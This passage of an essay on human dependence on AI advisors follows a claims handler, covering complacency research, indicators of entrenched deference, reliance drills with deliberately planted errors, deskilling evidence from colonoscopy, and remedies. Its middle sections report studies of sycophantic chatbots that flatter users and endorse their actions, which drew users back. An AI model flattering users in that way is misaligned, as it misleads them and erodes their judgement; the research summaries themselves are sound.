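The system has not improved, but it looks better in her own records, which gives her an apparently good reason to check even less. She can correct this impression only with information that doesn't depend on her own checking, such as complaints from policyholders or her senior colleague's review of a random sample.

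She probably won't feel less confident as her deference becomes entrenched. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In one experiment, they randomly chose which of the 300 participants would see an AI-written plan. Seeing the plan raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan, and participants who relied on the plans wrote more detailed answers but tended to miss that step. Participants chose how much to rely on the plans, so those who relied on them most may have been less careful to begin with.

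Psychologists described similar behaviour decades before chatbots. In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers monitor an automated system while doing other tasks in a flight simulation. The volunteers noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, which the researchers called complacency. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a very reliable computer aid missed events it failed to mention, and followed it even when accurate instruments contradicted it. According to *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024), later reviews found that such errors are most likely when a task is complex or people are short of time. The paper also mentions the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Police said the crash would have been "entirely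 avoidable" if the human driver had paid more attention to the road.

A driver or pilot usually finds out within seconds that the automation has failed. The handler may never find out that a policyholder should have been paid, so she can stay complacent for much longer.

### What to record

The handler can keep track of six things, most of which take only a few minutes a week.

| Indicator | How to record it | Warning sign |
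|---|---|---|
| Answers formed before asking | Mark each claim on which she wrote an answer before she saw the system's | The share falls, or she writes "I don't know" more often |
| Advice checked | Count the answers she compared with the policy itself | The share falls although nobody has tested the system again |
| Switches on disagreement | Note who gave way, and why | She almost always gives way and can't say why |
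| Errors caught | Plant mistakes, or have a colleague recheck a random sample | She catches a smaller share |
| Unaided accuracy | Have a colleague mark claims that she decided alone | She gets fewer right than she used to |
| Cost of a day without the advisor | Switch it off one day a month and count claims finished and mistakes made | She does worse than on earlier days without it |

The first three indicators describe habits, which will probably change before unaided accuracy does. But habits can also change for good reasons, since someone whose system has passed a demanding test should check it less. A fall in unaided accuracy is harder to dismiss, and it also makes the person less able to notice the system's errors.

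To tell whether she is becoming dependent on an AI advisor, a claims handler should compare her recent days without it to her earlier days without it. The gap between days with and without the advisor can be misleading. Suppose she used to finish 50 claims a day with it and 30 without it. If she now finishes 70 with it and 30 without it, the gap has doubled only because the advisor has become more useful. If she now finishes 50 with it and 10 without it, the gap is just as large, but it has grown because she gets less done on her own, which is a bad sign.

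She can test her own judgment on a sample of claims. If each week she answers ten randomly chosen claims before seeing the system's answers, she will have about 130 answers after three months. With that many, she would probably notice if her accuracy fell from 70% to 55% between one quarter and the next, but not if it fell to 65%. Someone else has to mark her answers, without using the system's answers as the key.

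Written work often has no single answer to switch to, but the similarity between the advisor's draft and the final text can serve as a measure of reliance. Colombatto and colleagues and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) both use this measure. High similarity is only a reason to look more closely, because the draft may have been good.

How often people use AI is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to how well they use it. In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who used AI at least once a week over-relied on an assistant's advice about 30% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for less frequent users.

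Questionnaires can also miss dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter said they felt dependent on chatbots, but as a group they didn't score as dependent on existing scales. Participants described dependence as using a chatbot constantly, to save effort, and for tasks they could do themselves, and many mentioned feeling that their abilities were fading. Many of the scales come from addiction research and measure things like preoccupation and loss of control. The claims handler might feel none of these and still be unable to do her job without the system.

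### Planting mistakes on purpose

Hunter and colleagues propose reliance drills to measure how many errors people catch. In a drill, an organisation secretly adds a mistake to an AI system's output and sees whether the user rejects it. The organisation can edit the output by hand or give the model hidden instructions to produce a convincing wrong answer. Many companies already run similar tests by sending employees fake scam emails.

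Accepting a mistake is a sign of entrenched deference only if the user should have been able to catch it. Researchers often call any acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* does. Hunter and colleagues count people as over-reliant only when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. Under this definition, an insurance handler who never understood subsidence claims isn't over-reliant if she accepts a wrong answer about one. But a handler who once understood them also stops counting as over-reliant when she loses the skill to do better alone, even though she has become more dependent on the system. Her employer should therefore judge her reliance against what she could do before the system arrived, or against what a trained colleague can do without it.

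Hunter and colleagues divide the work into five steps: choose the mistake, assess the risk, run the drill, look for harm it may have caused, and help people who failed. One of their examples is a system that drafts doctors' emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but medically important mistake. If a doctor tried to send that email, the software would block it and somebody would immediately tell her about the mistake. Doctors could suspend the drills when something was urgent. Training courses would follow only if many doctors failed. In some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

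Employees may resent being tricked by these drills, and work anxiously because the next answer could be a trap. They may also become so suspicious that they reject good advice, or switch to a chatbot their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose of the drills after each one and watching for these effects. It would also help to score how employees respond to correct answers, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would pass every drill. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) did this with five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors, and counted both the errors that participants missed and the correct plans and drafts that they doubted for no reason.

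Planted mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Testers can make them more realistic by leaving a gap in the information and letting the system fill it. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, an AI-generated profile of a typical customer made up an answer to a question it couldn't answer, and the researchers recorded whether users adopted that answer. An insurer could similarly remove the surveyor's report from a file and see whether the handler notices that the system's answer is unsupported.

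Drills take a long time to reveal a decline in one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 50% in the share of planted mistakes a handler catches, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the insurer needs about 39 drills before the fall and 39 after it. For a fall from 80% to 65%, it needs about 138 in each period. Running 39 drills takes nine months at one planted mistake a week, or 39,000 emails at one in a thousand. A team of ten handlers with one drill each per week would reach 39 in a month, but the result would describe the team as a whole, not any one handler.

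An insurer that already knows how often a handler usually catches planted mistakes can get an earlier, rougher warning from ten of them. A handler who still catches 80% has about a 3% chance of catching five or fewer, compared with 62% for one whose rate has fallen to 50%.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of reliance drills in ordinary work. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with at least 150 medical students, in which one group would answer questions alone, a second with AI advice, and a third with the same advice plus one or two drills and feedback. It would show whether a drill makes people more careful for the next hour, but not whether regular drills preserve a skill for years.

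### Deference in personal conversations

Personal advice is harder to mark as right or wrong, so most research on it has looked at what people say to chatbots and how they feel about them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or decisions that depend on their own values. The most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

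Such risks were more common in conversations about relationships and health. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges, and seemed to send the AI's messages word for word. Some users later regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me".

A rate of one severe case per 1,000 conversations doesn't mean that one user in 1,000 is affected. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had three a day could have about one severe case a year. But a few people probably account for many of the cases. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they couldn't count the people affected or see whether anyone deferred more from month to month, which is what entrenchment would look like.

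The researchers found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, with the clearest increase after May 2025. They don't know why, but different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

High ratings for such conversations are worrying because developers use ratings to train their models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them too much. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of online posts where other readers thought the writer had behaved badly.

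In two experiments, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 1,604 participants to sycophantic or more critical AI responses. People who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This suggests another loop, in which agreement brings users back and their approval trains the next model to agree even more. But the experiments tested only the first part of this loop, and they measured people's stated willingness to return after one conversation, which does not establish dependence.

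In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, randomly assigning them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic version were more inclined to turn to their AI for advice instead of to friends and family (by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). They didn't spend less time with other people or become less intellectually humble.

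The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they can attribute these differences to sycophancy. But the differences are small, and the conversations were about questionable choices, where flattery was most likely to do harm. The shift toward asking the AI also appeared early and then persisted, whereas a feedback loop should make it grow. Only participants' feeling that the AI understood them increased over the three weeks.

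Longer studies have had to rely on surveys. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times in six months, with 21 to 36 people taking part each time. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 48% of answers were correct, but participants' belief in their answers was 35 percentage points higher. The survey had no comparison group and its participants changed between waves, so it can't show that AI use caused the overconfidence.

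In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) contacted 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in which the participants had shown no measurable increase in dependence. People who had started with stronger motives of any kind for using AI reported more use that was hard to control and interfered with their lives. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequent use did. But Suh and colleagues measured these problems only at the follow-up, so they can't show that the motives came before the problems. A third factor, such as long-lasting stress, could have caused both.

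### Loss of unaided skill

Researchers have to test people without the AI to find out whether they lose a skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge over a month whether news items were real or fake. Discussing the items with an AI system improved their accuracy by 21% on average. But when they judged new items alone right after these discussions, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start.

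That looks like a loss of skill, but participants also judged some items before each discussion, and how well they did on those didn't change significantly. Each test had only a few items, and all the participants used the AI, so the later decline could have come from boredom, tiredness or harder items. The result is better evidence that people didn't learn from the AI than that it made them worse.

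The most discussed case comes from medicine. Endoscopists use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 Polish study, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they began using such software routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the result as a hypothesis to test, because a before-and-after difference could also reflect different patients or a heavier workload. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a short commentary, also urges caution.

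A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
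| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. But their margins of error are also consistent with a fall of about 5 percentage points in each group, not much smaller than the fall in Poland. By the last period, the less experienced doctors also had an average of about 17 months more practice, which should have improved their results, so a stable result could hide some loss of skill. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

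AI might help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that endoscopists who trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who trained without it. The study used past records and included only six doctors, so the result may reflect differences between the individuals. By contrast, Suh and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which better performance with AI hid a gradual loss of expertise.

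The randomised studies of sycophancy can show cause, but they measured attitudes rather than skills, and none lasted longer than three weeks. The colonoscopy studies followed a real skill for months or years, but did not randomly assign doctors to use the software. To show that an advisor causes people to lose a skill, researchers would have to choose its users at random, wait several months, withdraw it from everyone, and test both groups on the same new cases. An insurer could do this when it introduces a new system, by giving it to a random half of its handlers six months before the rest.

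### When a lost skill does no harm

According to Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values, or to act on those values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, for example, isn't disempowered. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself either, since children sensibly defer to their parents and some adults choose to live under another person's authority.

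This distinction is useful, but people whose picture of the world has become distorted rarely know it. A more practical question for the handler is whether someone would notice before the system did serious harm, and whether someone could take over, if it became worse tomorrow and nobody told her.

A driver whose faulty GPS leads her to a lake can see the error and ask for directions. A claims handler who had stopped reading policies would not notice bad advice from an AI, but her senior colleague might, if he still reviewed a sample of her claims. The insurer can therefore tolerate some loss of skill among its handlers, though perhaps not for long. The senior colleague learned to judge claims by deciding thousands of them himself, and if the present handlers never do that, nobody will be able to replace him when he retires. An institution should therefore ask whether anyone will be able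 to notice bad advice in ten years, as well as whether anyone can now.

Noticing a mistake may also require different skills from doing the work. A hospital might decide that its nurses no longer need to calculate doses quickly by hand, but must still recognise a dose that is ten times too high. It would then train and test them only on recognising such errors.

The question is less useful for the daughter and her father's care. Even if her assistant stayed reliable and a better one were available, she would lose something if she could no longer weigh his wishes against his safety. Sharma and colleagues would count this loss as harm, because she needs that ability in order to act on her own values. Someone who thinks the earring's wearers lived well would disagree.

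### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Most experiments on remedies lasted a single session, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. They can show that a remedy makes people follow bad advice less often during the session, but not that it preserves their judgement over the years.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer has better support than most methods. In several experiments, people relied less on wrong advice, on average, when they had to answer first or were otherwise made to think before accepting the AI's answer. In one of the experiments de Jong cites, people who enjoy difficult thinking benefited most. In his own experiment, people reasoned for themselves when they felt able to and followed the AI when they didn't. Answering first may therefore help least after someone has lost a skill, so the handler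 should start while she still has hers.

Systems can also force people to reflect, for instance by asking what evidence would change their mind. De Jong warns that users may learn to click through such questions, as they do with repeated warnings. People who reflect only when the software prompts them may also forget how to do it unprompted. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research finding that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

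Regular practice without the advisor seems likely to help people keep a skill, but none of these studies compared people who practised this way with people who didn't. De Jong cites a study of chess players in which improvement depended on how they used AI feedback, which suggests that the kind of practice matters too. If the handler decided a tenth of her claims alone, at 70% accuracy instead of the system's 95%, policyholders would get more wrong decisions. If she instead answers before seeing the system's advice, and sends the claims where they disagree to her colleague, she gets the same practice and the insurer still benefits from the system. Randomly withholding advice also gives people practice, but it is suitable only where a worse decision does little harm.

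No trial cited here tests rotating between advisors. Rotation makes it easier to leave a supplier and may reveal that one system has become worse. It does not maintain or improve the handler's own skill, because copying two systems in turn takes no more thought than copying one.

An employer can also limit what people delegate, for example by requiring handlers to decide all claims above £20,000 themselves. This gives handlers some practice, but on the claims where mistakes cost the most. It would be safer to set aside a random share of ordinary claims and have handlers decide those before seeing the AI's answer. Strict limits, like drills, may also drive people to chatbots that nobody monitors. And an insurer will be under pressure to drop any measure that takes time if its competitors let their handlers accept every AI answer immediately.

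Letting users choose a more critical advisor is unlikely to be enough. In a separate test by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

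The handler should therefore decide in advance which results will make her change her habits, while she can still judge them well. For example, she might write her own answer to every claim for the next month if she catches five or fewer of ten planted mistakes, or if her unaided accuracy falls below 60%. Her judgement is only half as useful for detecting the system's mistakes at 60% as it was at 70%, but she still has some skill to build on. If she waits until the system starts to fail, she will have to relearn the work while its mistakes are reaching policyholders.
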